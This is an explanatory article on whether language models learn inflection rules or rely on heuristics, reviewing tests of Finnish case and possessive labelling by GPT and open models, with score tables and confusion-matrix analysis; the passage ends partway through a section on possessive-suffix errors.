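# Do language models learn grammatical rules or rely on heuristics? Evidence from tests of inflection and case

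## Inflection, case, and what it means to have a rule

Inflection is the change in a word's form that marks a grammatical property such as number, tense or case, as in *house* and *houses* or *open* and *opened*. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to inflect without lessons in grammar, by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They come to write fluent English, and also fluent Finnish and German, which have far more inflection. Linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models learn the rules of the grammar or learn shortcuts that nearly always give the right form and store the common forms whole. The difference hardly shows in ordinary text, so researchers test the models on single words, many of them rare or invented.

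### Case and the Finnish noun

Case is the marking of a noun's role in the sentence. English has kept it mainly in pronouns (*he* sees me, I see *him*) and otherwise relies on word order and prepositions. Finnish puts it in the ending of the noun and has fifteen cases. The table gives six of them for *talo*, "house". The forms come from Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2024), *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words*, a test of language models on nouns of this kind. (An FST, or finite-state transducer, is a hand-written rule program that generates or analyses inflected forms.)

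| Case | Singular | Plural | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| nominative | talo | talot | house, as subject |
| genitive | talon | talojen | of the house |
| partitive | taloa | taloja | house, as a partial or ongoing object |
| inessive | talossa | taloissa | in the house |
| elative | talosta | taloista | out of the house |
| abessive | talotta | taloitta | without a house |

*Talo* is the lemma, the form under which a dictionary lists the word. Finnish can add a possessive suffix after the case ending to mark the owner, so *talossani* is "in my house" and *talostamme* is "out of our house". Moisio and colleagues worked with twelve of the cases. With two numbers and six options for the owner (none, or one of five suffixes), a single noun has 144 combinations. A regular English verb has four forms, as Pinker and Prince point out in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), and a Spanish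 one has about 50. Few Finns are likely to have met every form of an uncommon noun, yet they make and understand new forms without trouble.

Grammatical forms and functions rarely match one to one. Linguists use the term syncretism for one form that serves several grammatical functions. English *-ed* appears in the past tense (*it opened*), the perfect (*it has opened*) and the passive (*it was being opened*). Finnish *taloni* can mean "my house" or "my houses". When Moisio and colleagues asked for the number of such words outside a sentence, they had to accept more than one answer.

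Syncretism also makes correct answers harder to interpret. The German article *der* is used for masculine subjects, but also for feminine nouns in the dative (roughly "to the") and the genitive. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) uses the German articles as its test case for this reason. A model that uses *der* correctly may have worked out gender and case, or it may have linked *der* to certain neighbouring words.

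### Rules, heuristics and memorised forms

A rule, in the strict sense, is a procedure that applies to every word of a category. McClelland and Patterson described such a rule for the English past tense in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), although they did not believe in such rules themselves. The rule takes any item identified only as a verb stem and adds *d*, and a later step determines whether the ending sounds as in *loved*, *liked* or *hated*. It applies regardless of the verb's meaning, frequency or resemblance to other verbs. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, doubt that human grammar contains any such rules, but the strict notion is still useful for testing because its predictions can turn out wrong.

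A memorised form is one that a speaker or model reproduces from what they have heard or read, without deriving it. Each such form becomes familiar separately. Pinker and Prince note that people readily say *forgo the pleasure*, but the past tense *forwent* seems almost unusable, while a rare regular verb such as *incommode* becomes no odder in the past tense. On their account, speakers store *forwent* separately and must have met it often enough for it to sound natural, whereas they can form *incommoded* from the verb.

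A heuristic is a cue that usually gives the right answer but fails when the grammar requires a different one. Moisio and colleagues describe one for the Finnish possessive suffixes that uses only the last two letters of a word: *ni* means "my", *si* means "your" (one owner), *me* means "our", *ne* means "your" (several owners), and anything else is third person. This would be right for every word in their test, because all of them had a possessive suffix. It fails on *vesi*, "water", which ends in *si* but has no possessive suffix ("your water" is *vetesi*). A looser kind of heuristic is analogy, in which a new word takes the inflection of the known words that sound most like it.

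| Test item | Rule | Heuristic | Memorised forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very frequent form | Correct, unless the word is an exception | Usually correct | Correct, exceptions included |
| Rare word | As accurate as on frequent words | Correct where the cue holds | No answer, unless the form occurred in training |
| Invented word | As accurate as on real words | Correct if the word carries the usual cue | No answer |
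| Look-alike, a form that resembles another category | Correct | Wrong, and in a predictable direction | Correct if the form itself is familiar |

Many of the predictions in this table do not distinguish the three accounts. All three predict success on very frequent regular forms, so a high score on everyday vocabulary is weak evidence for any of them. A rule and a heuristic also both predict success on rare and invented words with ordinary endings, because the two-letter cue works as well on those words as on *talo*. Good performance on them therefore rules out pure memorisation but does not establish a rule. Success on familiar look-alikes is evidence against the heuristic but does not rule out memorisation, since a model that has seen *vesi* many thousands of times can label it correctly from memory as well as by rule. The most informative test item is a rare or invented form that also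 resembles the wrong category.

Pure memorisation is also hard to observe because a language model seldom declines to answer. When it has no stored form, it produces a guess based on some cue. In practice, a model that relies on memorisation should therefore be less accurate on unfamiliar forms than on familiar ones.

The accounts can also be true together. In the theory that McClelland and Patterson criticise, English speakers use both memory and a rule. They first look for a stored exception such as *went*, and add the regular ending only if they find none. A language model could combine memory and a rule in a similar way, or it could apply a rule to one case ending and a cue to another.

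Invented material helps only if it is new to the model. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a study of how models follow made-up grammatical rules in altered English, searched Google for key phrases from its prompts. It also checked whether short word sequences in eight large text collections would be enough to predict the right answers.

### The dispute over the English past tense

The contrast between rule and memory is older than language models. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psychologist Jean Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of a bird-like animal called a *wug*, then showed them two and asked for the plural. She reasoned that a child may have memorised *witches*, but one who gives *gutches* as the plural of the invented *gutch* has a rule. The children supplied *wugs* 91% of the time. The same share supplied *glasses*, but only 36%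 could make *tasses* from the invented *tass*, so many knew the familiar plural without knowing the general pattern. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered another explanation of such abilities in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). They trained a small neural network, a set of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with practice, to turn the sound of a verb stem into the sound of its past tense, without writing any rule into it. They compared the network to a honeycomb, whose shape a rule can describe although the process that makes it contains no such rule. Like children, the network first got irregular verbs right, then produced errors like *comed*, and later recovered. After training on 420 verbs, it got over 90% of the sound features right on 86 others, and its answers for *cling* included *clung*.

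Pinker and Prince's long 1988 reply to Rumelhart and McClelland rests partly on the same results. Of the 86 unseen verbs, 72 were regular. Rumelhart and McClelland stressed that the network's strong responses included the correct past tense for 60 of these. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures, because 12 of the 60 also had a strong wrong response and the other 12 regular verbs had no strong correct one. The errors were also unlike human ones, such as *membled* for the past of *mail* and *toureder* for *tour*. Pinker and Prince attributed this to the network's design. It could represent only responses to particular sounds, not "any verb stem", so it could fail to produce a past tense for a stem with unfamiliar sounds. A rule that adds *d* to a stem works whatever the stem sounds like. They concluded that explicit rules are needed to explain how people inflect. In a later letter, they added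 that they had never claimed such networks could not in principle learn the past-tense rule, and that their question was which theory is true of people.

That qualification matters for language models, where the question is what the model itself does, whether or not people do the same. The two questions should be kept separate because people don't always follow a strict rule. In Berko's study, 75% of the adults turned the invented verb *gling* into *glang* or *glung*, by analogy with verbs like *cling*, where a strict rule gives *glinged*. Later networks also differ from people. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) lists studies that gave invented verbs to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and found only a weak correlation with human judgements.

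Newer work on models' internal representations has also weakened the old opposition between networks and symbols. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) examined seven large language models. They found that an equation that pairs each element with a position, such as *cats* with "subject", could closely reproduce the models' internal representations, and that behaviour hardly changed when they replaced the representations with the equation's output. They could also edit a representation so that a model treated *the clever doctor helped the lawyer* as if the lawyer were the clever one. A network with no written rules can evidently hold the kind of structure that rules operate on, as Pinker and Prince had allowed. Rules require such structure, but its presence doesn't settle whether a model applies the abessive ending to every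 Finnish noun or only to those that resemble nouns it has often seen in that case.

### What a model reads, and what a tester asks

The 1986 network received each verb as a set of features taken from overlapping runs of three sounds. Current language models mostly read tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model treats as single units. The common method for making tokens keeps frequent letter sequences whole and splits rare ones, without regard to grammar. A linguist would divide the Finnish word *lyhtyjämme*, a partitive plural meaning "our lanterns", into *lyhty* (lantern), *jä* (plural and partitive) and *mme* (our). OpenAI's GPT models of 2023 split it into *ly*, *ht*, *y*, *j*, *äm* and *me*, as Moisio and colleagues show, while Poro, a model trained on Finnish, English and computer code, split it into *ly*, *hty* and *jämme*.

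Poro thus received the case and the owner as one unit. A person who sees the letters can easily use the two-letter cue, but Poro could use it only if training had taught it that the unit *jämme* ends in *me*. Some errors on rare forms may therefore come from how the word was split, even in a model that handles the same ending well elsewhere.

Testers also have to decide what to ask for. They can ask for a label, such as the case of *talossani*. This is a metalinguistic question, one about language rather than a use of it, and answering it correctly requires knowing the names of the categories as well as understanding the form. Like Berko, they can instead ask for a form, such as the word for "in my house". The names then matter less, but the model may produce a common form from memory. Or they can have the model choose between sentences, usually a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in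 one grammatical detail, such as *the keys are here* and *the keys is here*. The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences and doesn't have to mention grammar.

A Finn who has forgotten school grammar may fail a test of labeling cases but do perfectly on tests of forming and choosing them. A model can show the same split, so scores from different kinds of test are not interchangeable. Probability tests have their own problems. Moisio and colleagues object to a 2023 experiment by Wilcox, Futrell and Levy that treated *yesterday* as an unacceptable next word after *I know that the lion devoured*, because the word is acceptable if the sentence continues with *yesterday's leftovers*.

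Moisio and colleagues asked for labels partly because, they argued, a direct question leaves little room for such accidents. They also assumed that a model that had grasped a rule as perfectly as humans do would answer explicit questions about it as well as humans do, though they granted that a model might fail the question and still use the word correctly. Their conclusion about rules depends heavily on that assumption.

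## The Finnish noun test: how it was built and how models scored

Moisio and colleagues presented their test in August 2024 at a workshop on cognitive modelling and computational linguistics in Bangkok. Finnish suited their purpose because, although fewer than ten million people speak it, developers can train on about 32 billion tokens of Finnish text, and GPT-4 writes it fluently. Moisio and colleagues reasoned that if language models are good at learning grammar from text, GPT-4 should know how Finnish nouns inflect. They tested this on noun forms that were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data.

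### Twenty-five million word forms

The words came from Omorfi, an open-source transducer for Finnish. Its dictionary holds about 500,000 words, some 140,000 of them nouns. Moisio and colleagues used it to inflect every noun for every combination of number, case and possessive suffix, which yielded about 25 million forms. With 144 combinations per noun, the expected total is only about 20 million. The rest probably come from combinations with more than one correct form. For example, *talostaan* and *talostansa* both mean "out of his, her or their house". The forms leave out the comitative and instructive cases, which Omorfi does not support, and the accusative, which has no distinct written form.

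They drew 2,000 forms at random from this pool, all with a possessive suffix. Each form had one of 120 possible labels, based on whether it was singular or plural, which of twelve cases it was in, and which of five owners its suffix marked. A model guessing at random would get the whole label right less than 1% of the time.

Random drawing gave every noun in the dictionary the same chance of selection, however rare, and rare cases came up about as often as common ones. About a tenth of the test words were abessive forms, which are very rare in ordinary Finnish. Drawing nouns this way made the test easier in one respect, because rare nouns tend to inflect regularly and the sample probably contained few irregular words. Moisio and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to know whether the models had learned even the most systematic patterns.

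Omorfi also makes mistakes. Moisio and colleagues checked the first 200 words of the sample by hand and found six with a wrong inflection, so they put the program's accuracy at about 97% and treated that as the highest score a model could reach. Because they checked only 200 words, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A model could still score above 97%, since a word with a faulty stem may have the right ending, and the model could give it the same label as Omorfi did.

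### Why they did not use a published list

Moisio and colleagues rejected existing collections of inflected Finnish words, such as MorphyNet and UniMorph, partly because they contain few forms with as many parts as *tarttumassamme*, "in our infection". A model can do well on shorter words after learning only the most common types of inflection.

They also worried about contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data. Developers train large models on text from all over the internet, which probably includes the published word collections and their labels. A model could then score well by recalling the labels.

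Generated forms reduce both problems. Moisio and colleagues did not search any training text for their 2,000 words, so they inferred, rather than showed, that the words were new to the models. The inference is reasonable for an uncommon noun that combines a rare case with the suffix for plural "your", but weaker for a common noun in a common case. They published the test words with their code, and they note that this exposes the list to the same contamination as the older ones. Anyone who tests a 2026 model should therefore draw a fresh sample from the 25 million forms.

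### One word from prompt to score

One of the test words is *kansoiltanne* ("from your peoples"), which a Finnish speaker can break into parts. The stem *kansa* ("people" in the sense of a nation) becomes *kanso* before the plural marker *i*, *lta* marks the ablative case ("from"), and *nne* means "your" when addressing more than one person.

The prompt began with an instruction in Finnish to parse nouns in a fixed pattern: inflected form, base form, number, case, possessive suffix. Up to ten solved examples followed. In the first, *vedessämme* ("in our water") had the base form *vesi* and the labels singular, inessive and first person plural. The last line contained only *kansoiltanne*, its base form *kansa* and a comma, and the model had to continue it with the Finnish for "plural, ablative, second person plural".

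The model received the lemma, so it did not have to work out that *kansoi-* belongs to *kansa*. It saw the word without a surrounding sentence, and the pattern left no room for written reasoning before the answer.

Moisio and colleagues ran the test with no examples, one, five and ten, always using the same examples in the same order. Besides showing the format, the examples supplied the names of the categories:

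| Examples in the prompt | Numbers named | Cases named | Owners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 5 |
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 2 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 5 |

Even the longest prompt had no example of the nominative or the abessive, so a model had to supply those two names itself. This is a small handicap on the abessive, which would have been the rarest case in its training data.

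For each word, Moisio and colleagues scored number, case and suffix separately, and counted the word as fully correct only if all three were right. A model that labelled *kansoiltanne* "plural, allative, second person plural" would get credit for number and suffix, but not for case or the combined score. They counted a reply that named no category as an error. GPT-4-turbo lost some points this way because OpenAI had tuned it for conversation, and it often asked for clarification when it did not recognise a word.

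The combined score can look much worse than the separate scores for number, case and suffix. Suppose a hypothetical model gets the number right for 95% of words, the case for 85% and the suffix for 98%. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right for 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.98, or about 79%. Without that assumption, the combined score could range from 78%, if no word had more than one error, to 85%, if every word with a wrong number or suffix also had the wrong case. A combined score near 80% can therefore come from a model that gets two of the three categories right at least 95% of the time.

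### How the four models did

Moisio and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo (the November 2023 preview) and older GPT-3.5-turbo, Meta's open model Llama2-70B, and Poro-34B. They chose GPT-4-turbo and the largest Llama2 because these did better in trials than an earlier GPT-4 and smaller Llama2 models. They also adjusted the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The GPT models did best at zero, where the most probable token is always chosen, and the other two did marginally better at 0.5.

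GPT-4-turbo did far better than the other models, with close to 100% accuracy on the possessive suffix. Moisio and colleagues present the combined scores in a chart. In *Kielimallien soveltaminen suomen kielen oppimisessa* ("Applying language models in learning Finnish"), Uitti (2025) reads GPT-4-turbo's score from that chart as about 80% with five or ten examples. Uitti also notes that the models had the most trouble with case. GPT-3.5-turbo struggled, and Llama2 and Poro failed almost completely on the combined task.

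The weaker models had different strengths. Llama2 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the suffix but worse on number and case. Poro beat Llama2 on number and lost to it on the other two, although its developers had trained it specifically on Finnish. For number, Moisio and colleagues also published the counts for these two open models, from which exact scores follow:

| Examples in the prompt | Llama2-70B, number correct (of 2,000) | Poro-34B, number correct (of 2,000) |
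|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,183 (59%) | 979 (49%) |
| 1 | 1,012 (51%) | 1,142 (57%) |
| 5 | 1,252 (63%) | 1,358 (68%) |
| 10 | 1,350 (68%) | 1,441 (72%) |

Guessing at random between singular and plural would get about half of these right, so even the best scores here are poor. When the prompt held one example, a singular noun, Llama2 answered "singular" for 1,946 of the 2,000 words and Poro for 1,787. Both models seem largely to have repeated the label in the example. With ten examples, five singular and five plural, Poro favoured "plural" instead. It labelled 1,063 of the 1,076 plurals correctly, but it called most of the singulars plural too and got only 378 of 924 right. With no examples, some of Poro's failures came from the format, since 701 of its replies gave neither "singular" nor "plural". Llama2 gave only 50 such replies.

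Moisio and colleagues concluded that GPT-4-turbo had not acquired the rules of Finnish inflection as completely as its fluent writing would suggest, and that it relied on "some other set of heuristics" that overlaps with the rules. GPT-4-turbo could easily inflect a Finnish word in all the cases and name each one, and it used every case label even without examples. They therefore presumed that its errors came from difficulty extending its knowledge of the categories to rare and complicated forms. That is plausible, but they did not run the same prompt on common nouns in simple forms, which would confirm it.

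### A small network as a yardstick

A score of about 80% means little without some idea of how hard the task is. To get one, Moisio and colleagues trained three small recurrent neural networks, one each for number, case and suffix. A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. These came from a beginners' tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, where such a network classifies words letter by letter. They had three layers of 128 units, and Moisio and colleagues made no attempt to improve the settings. The networks learned from labelled Omorfi forms that were not in the test. Their combined accuracy rose with the amount of training:

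| Training words | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| 800 | 0.380 |
| 4,000 | 0.765 |
| 8,000 | 0.774 |
| 40,000 | 0.821 |
| 80,000 | 0.840 |

A Finnish noun's written form evidently contains most of the information needed to label it. A simple program with no knowledge of what Finnish words mean got three quarters of the labels right after training on 4,000 examples, fewer than one in 6,000 of the forms in the pool. On the suffix alone, the networks reached 100%.

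However, increasing the training set twentyfold, from 4,000 to 80,000 words, reduced the error rate only from 23.5% to 16%. Omorfi's own mistakes could account for about three of those sixteen points. So the networks did not learn a rule in the strict sense for every category either, though a larger or better-adjusted network might have.

GPT-4-turbo never reached 0.840, but its comparison with the much smaller networks favours them. They were trained only for this task, on tens of thousands of labelled words from the same source as the test, while GPT-4-turbo saw ten. If GPT-4-turbo scored about 0.80, it matched a network trained on somewhere between 8,000 and 40,000 labelled words. It must have learned a great deal about Finnish endings from ordinary text, which has no case labels. At that score, it still got about a fifth of the words wrong, whereas someone who always applied the rules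 correctly would have got them right, except where Omorfi made mistakes.

### Uitti's tests of newer models

Uitti wrote his thesis at the University of Vaasa to find out whether language models could help English speakers learn Finnish. In May 2025 he gave seven models 18 inflected words (six verbs, six nouns and six adjectives), each in a fresh conversation, and asked for the dictionary form, the name of the inflected form and an English translation. He tried four prompts, two in Finnish and two in English, with a solved example in one of each pair. He gave a full point for a name that matched the standard dictionary of Finnish, and half a point for one that was partly right, such as the correct case with the wrong number. The table shows each model's lowest and highest score for naming the form.

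| Model | Lowest of four prompts | Highest of four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning version) | 89% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 89% | 94% |
| Microsoft Copilot (Think Deeper setting) | 83% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-r1 14B | 11% | 31% |

The first four are large models that run in data centres, and the other three are small enough to run on a personal computer. GPT-4o got a perfect score with three of the four prompts. Llama's zero came from the Finnish prompt without an example, where its answers sometimes didn't name the form.

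This test is much easier than the one from 2024. All the words come from a list of the 9,996 most frequent words in Finnish newspapers, and even number 9,956, *notkahdus* ("slump"), is familiar to any adult Finn. None of the forms has a possessive suffix, and the nouns appear in only two cases, the genitive and the illative ("into"). A perfect score on words this familiar is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. The test also has only 18 words, so each is worth more than five percentage points, and a model that would fail on 15% of such words still has about a 5% chance of getting them all right. GPT-4o's result therefore does not show that newer models would have passed the 2024 test.

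The thesis also covers the opposite task, inflecting words from their dictionary forms. In March and April 2025 Uitti gave four large and three small models seven verbs, ten nouns and six adjectives to inflect. For the nouns he asked for only four cases, all of them common, in the singular and plural. With every prompt, each large model made at most one mistake in the 80 noun forms.

Verbs were harder because he included rare forms such as the potential, which expresses that something probably happens. GPT-4o's score on verbs ranged from 74% to 94% depending on the prompt. Some errors were misspellings, such as *toteam* for *totean* ("I note"). Others were correct Finnish forms used in the wrong place. When the answer was *todennee*, the potential of *todeta* ("to note"), GPT-4o gave the passive *todettaneen* with two prompts and the nonexistent forms *totennee* and *totenee* with the other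 two.

But *todennee* was also one of the 18 words in the naming test, where GPT-4o scored perfectly with three prompts, so it identified the form correctly each time. Uitti warns against comparing his tasks because some of the models changed between them, though GPT-4o was tested in both. If the comparison holds, the model could name a form that it could not make, whereas a Finn who has forgotten school grammar can make the form but not name it. The model's result is not very surprising, because the ending *-nee* clearly marks the potential, while producing the word also requires knowing that the *t* in the stem turns into *n*. So the labelling task that Moisio and colleagues chose is not always the harder one for a model, and a correct label does not guarantee that the model can inflect the word.

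One of the errors Uitti discusses is hardly an error. With all four prompts, GPT-4o gave the dictionary form of *riitteihin* as *riite*, a rare word that it translated as "frost", instead of the expected *riitti*, "rite". According to the dictionary, *riitteihin* is the illative plural of both nouns, and the prompt didn't specify which one Uitti meant. GPT-4o named the case and number correctly every time.

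In a last experiment, Uitti replaced every word of some sentences with its dictionary form and asked models to restore the inflection. He graded the results from zero to four by how close they came to the original. With a Finnish prompt and no example, GPT-4o averaged 3.8 on short everyday sentences and 3.2 on long ones. Part of the shortfall came from the task itself. For example, the dictionary forms of *Mikä sinun nimesi olikaan?* ("What was your name again?") don't show that the original was in the past tense, and the large models that ran online all gave the likelier present tense. Scores on such a test therefore depend on guessing what the writer meant as well as on knowing inflection. Moisio and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about single words.

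### Newer models and the 2,000 words

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2,000-word test on models from 2025 or 2026. Uitti collected his results before GPT-5 came out, and the 80% score comes from GPT-4-turbo, which is now three years old. How today's best models would score on Omorfi's rarest forms is therefore unknown.

The nearest thing to an update for Finnish is *IMPACT* (Saeed, Vehvilainen and colleagues, 2025), a test from Apple. It gave eight multilingual models short, generated test cases for inflection in Arabic, Russian, Finnish, Turkish and Hebrew. All eight did well in English but struggled with uncommon patterns in the other languages, especially when they had to judge whether an ungrammatical example was correct. Having a model reason step by step sometimes made the results worse. Rare forms were still a problem in September 2026, at least in Arabic. *YallaMorph*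 (2026) tested how well models produce Arabic forms after ten examples. The best performer, a GPT model, had high accuracy on frequent forms, but its accuracy fell steadily as the forms became rarer.

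## Confusions between similar forms: endings, frequency and word pieces

A model can do badly on rare forms for several reasons, and its wrong answers help distinguish between them. Blind guessing would spread errors over all the labels, whereas relying on a cue should produce the same mistake on words where the cue misleads. Moisio and colleagues published confusion matrices that show each model's errors under each prompt.

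### How to read a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true label, how often a model gave each label. This one shows how Llama2-70B labelled the number of the 2,000 test words after ten examples:

| True number | Model answered "singular" | Model answered "plural" |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | 791 | 167 |
| Plural | 483 | 559 |

The correct answers are on the diagonal, 791 + 559 = 1,350. Each row shows how Llama2 classified one kind of word. It called 483 of the 1,042 plurals singular (46%), but only 167 of the 958 singulars plural (17%). Each column shows how reliable one kind of answer was. Llama2 answered "singular" 1,274 times, and 38% of those answers were wrong. The overall accuracy of 68% does not show this bias towards the singular.

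Ambiguous words such as *taloni* belong in both rows, so the row totals can differ between models. Moisio and colleagues counted such a word under whichever correct label the model gave or, if the model was wrong, under whichever correct label came last in their data. Llama2's matrix therefore contains 958 singulars, while Poro's has 924 for the same words and prompt. The abessive and the partitive do not share forms in this way, and the test has 198 words in the abessive and 188 in the partitive.

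### Abessives labelled as partitives

The case error that Moisio and colleagues single out is that GPT-4-turbo often labelled abessives as partitives. The two cases mean quite different things. Besides partial or ongoing objects, the partitive has many uses that the abessive lacks. Uusi kielemme's *The Partitive Case*, a grammar page for learners of Finnish, lists its use after numbers and in negative sentences, among others. *Kaksi taloa* is "two houses", and *en näe taloa* is "I don't see the house". Nobody is likely to mix up these meanings with "without a house", so the cause is more likely to lie in the forms:

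| Noun | Genitive | Partitive | Abessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *talo*, house | talon | taloa | talotta |
| *maa*, land | maan | maata | maatta |
| *käsi*, hand | käden | kättä | kädettä |
| *huone*, room | huoneen | huonetta | huoneetta |

Moisio and colleagues give the example of the partitive *kättä* and the abessive *kädettä*. *Huonetta* and *huoneetta* are even closer, differing by only one letter. The two cases are nevertheless formed differently. A speaker can form the singular abessive by replacing the final *-n* of the genitive with *-tta* or *-ttä*, depending on the word's vowels. The partitive has no such uniform ending, since *talo* takes *-a*, *maa* takes *-ta* and *huone* takes *-tta*.

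A word ending in *-tta* can therefore be either abessive or partitive. Adding *-tta* to the dictionary form gives the abessive of *talo* (*talotta*) but the partitive of *huone* (*huonetta*). Many ordinary nouns ending in *-e* behave like *huone*, including *alue* ("area"), whose partitive *aluetta* was among the forms Uitti asked models to produce. The plurals of such nouns are just as similar, with *alueita* in the partitive and *alueitta* in the abessive. The words in the 2024 test also had a possessive suffix after the case ending, so the most similar pairs were like *huonettani* ("my room", partitive) and *huoneettani* ("without my room").

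GPT-4-turbo had the information it needed to tell the abessive from the partitive, because the prompt supplied the dictionary form. Someone who knows that the genitive of *huone* is *huoneen* can derive the abessive *huoneetta* and see that *huonetta* is a different form. A model that treats *-tta* as a partitive ending, because it was trained on so many words like *aluetta*, will get the abessives wrong.

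If resemblance were the only cause, partitives like *huonetta* should be mislabelled as abessives, just as abessives like *huoneetta* are mislabelled as partitives. Errors should also be more common on nouns like *huone* than on nouns like *talo*, whose partitive and abessive are easier to tell apart. Moisio and colleagues mention only abessives labelled as partitives, and they did not compare types of noun. Researchers could compare them by drawing equal numbers of both types from Omorfi's 25 million forms.

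Uitti's results do not show whether newer models still make this error, because neither of his word tests included an abessive.

### What the frequency of the cases adds

Moisio and colleagues suggest that frequency also plays a part. They cite figures from Kettunen's thesis *Sijamuodot haussa* ("Case forms in search", 2005), in which the partitive accounts for 16.2% of occurrences in Finnish text and the abessive for 0.1%. Kettunen found that the six most common cases, including the partitive, cover about 85% of the noun forms in text. The abessive is one of three cases that grammarians have traditionally called marginal, as Ylikoski notes in *Kielemme kääpiösijoista* (2020).

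These figures put the odds at 162 to 1 in favour of the partitive before anyone has looked at the form of the word. The ending then changes the odds, according to how strongly it favours one case over the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that some ending occurs on every abessive but on only one partitive in twenty. It favours the abessive by 20 to 1. The odds for the partitive are now

162 × 1/20 = 8.1 to 1.

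Counting gives the same result. In 100,000 nouns of ordinary text, about 16,200 would be partitives and 100 would be abessives. The ending would occur on 810 of the partitives and all 100 abessives. A reader who answered "partitive" whenever the ending appeared would be right about 89% of the time, even though the ending is strong evidence for the abessive. "Abessive" would be the better guess only if the ending were more than 162 times as common on abessives as on partitives.

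Answering "partitive" for words with this ending works on ordinary text but fails in the test, because Moisio and colleagues sampled the cases evenly. In their sample, the ending would occur on all 198 abessives and about 9 of the 188 partitives, so "partitive" would be right for about 9 of 207 words, or 4%.

The test settings may have made the effect look stronger. The GPT models were run at a temperature of zero, so a model that gave the partitive a probability of 89% and the abessive 11% would have answered "partitive" every time. Its errors would look the same as those of a model that gave the abessive no probability.

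Frequency mostly predicts errors from rare cases to common ones, which fits the direction that Moisio and colleagues report. But if frequency were the only cause, abessives would also be confused with the nominative, which is even more common than the partitive. The resemblance between abessive and partitive forms explains why abessives are confused with the partitive in particular.

Frequency should also make no difference to a model that applies the rule, because deriving the abessive from the genitive leaves no uncertainty for frequency to resolve. It can matter only if the model treats the ending as a partly reliable clue, which is how a heuristic works. If Moisio and colleagues are right that frequency caused the abessive errors, those errors are evidence that GPT-4-turbo did not apply the rule to those words.

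### Smaller models and their favourite labels

Frequent labels had a much cruder effect on Llama2 and Poro. Both gave a large share of the words one or two labels, and the favourites changed with the prompt. The matrices yield the following counts, each for a group of between three and nine cases:

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Favoured labels | Words counted | Got a favoured label | Really had one |
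|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 0 | nominative | 1,688 | 858 | 0 |
| Llama2-70B | 1 | inessive, elative | 1,117 | 1,034 | 378 |
| Llama2-70B | 10 | abessive | 728 | 444 | 198 |
| Poro-34B | 5 | allative | 542 | 348 | 0 |
| Poro-34B | 10 | partitive, ablative | 1,123 | 743 | 167 |

Some of these preferences have simple explanations. The nominative is the most common case and the dictionary form, so it is a natural default for a model given no examples. When given one example, which was in the inessive, Llama2 mostly repeated that label, as it did for number.

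Llama2's preference for the abessive after ten examples is odder, because none of the ten was an abessive. The case's Finnish name may explain this. *Abessiivi* begins like *ablatiivi* and ends like *inessiivi*, *essiivi* and *adessiivi*, all of which had just appeared in the prompt, so Llama2 may have combined parts of these names into a plausible label.

This preference also made Llama2 look good on abessives. It labelled 152 of the 198 correctly and called none of them partitive, but it also labelled 292 of the 530 words in the ablative, adessive and allative as abessive. Its score on abessives is therefore not good evidence that it had mastered a rare case that GPT-4-turbo had trouble with.

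Poro labelled many abessives as partitive, so its counts can show how much of this error is specific to the abessive. For each of six cases, the table gives the share of words that Poro wrongly labelled partitive.

| True case | Singular ending | Rough meaning | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abessive | -tta | without | 119 of 198 (60%) | 97 of 198 (49%) |
| translative | -ksi | becoming | 90 of 187 (48%) | 89 of 187 (48%) |
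| ablative | -lta | from | 66 of 167 (40%) | 24 of 167 (14%) |
| adessive | -lla | at, on | 70 of 196 (36%) | 50 of 196 (26%) |
| elative | -sta | out of | 73 of 208 (35%) | 97 of 208 (47%) |
| allative | -lle | to, onto | 34 of 167 (20%) | 25 of 167 (15%) |

With one example, Poro labelled more than half of the abessives partitive, although the prompt had not mentioned the partitive. This fits a preference for common cases. Abessives also received that label more often than any other case in the table, as the similar endings would predict. With ten examples, however, Poro labelled translatives partitive about as often as abessives, although the translative ending *-ksi* looks nothing like a partitive ending. Much of Poro's confusion therefore came from a general preference for the partitive. GPT-4-turbo labelled most cases correctly, so such a preference is a less likely explanation for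 its errors.

The smaller models allow only one comparison of errors in the two directions, and it gives little support to the frequency account. After five examples, Poro called 59 of the 198 abessives partitive and none of the 188 partitives abessive. But with that prompt it labelled only one of the abessives "abessive", so it was unlikely to give partitives that label by mistake.

### Plural "your" labelled as singular

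GPT-4-turbo made far fewer errors on the possessive suffix than on case, but the possessive errors are harder to reconcile with a rule. Checking the last two letters of a word would have been enough to score 100%, as the small networks did. GPT-4-turbo came close, but it sometimes labelled words ending in *-nne* ("your" when there are several owners) as second person singular, which is marked by *-si*.

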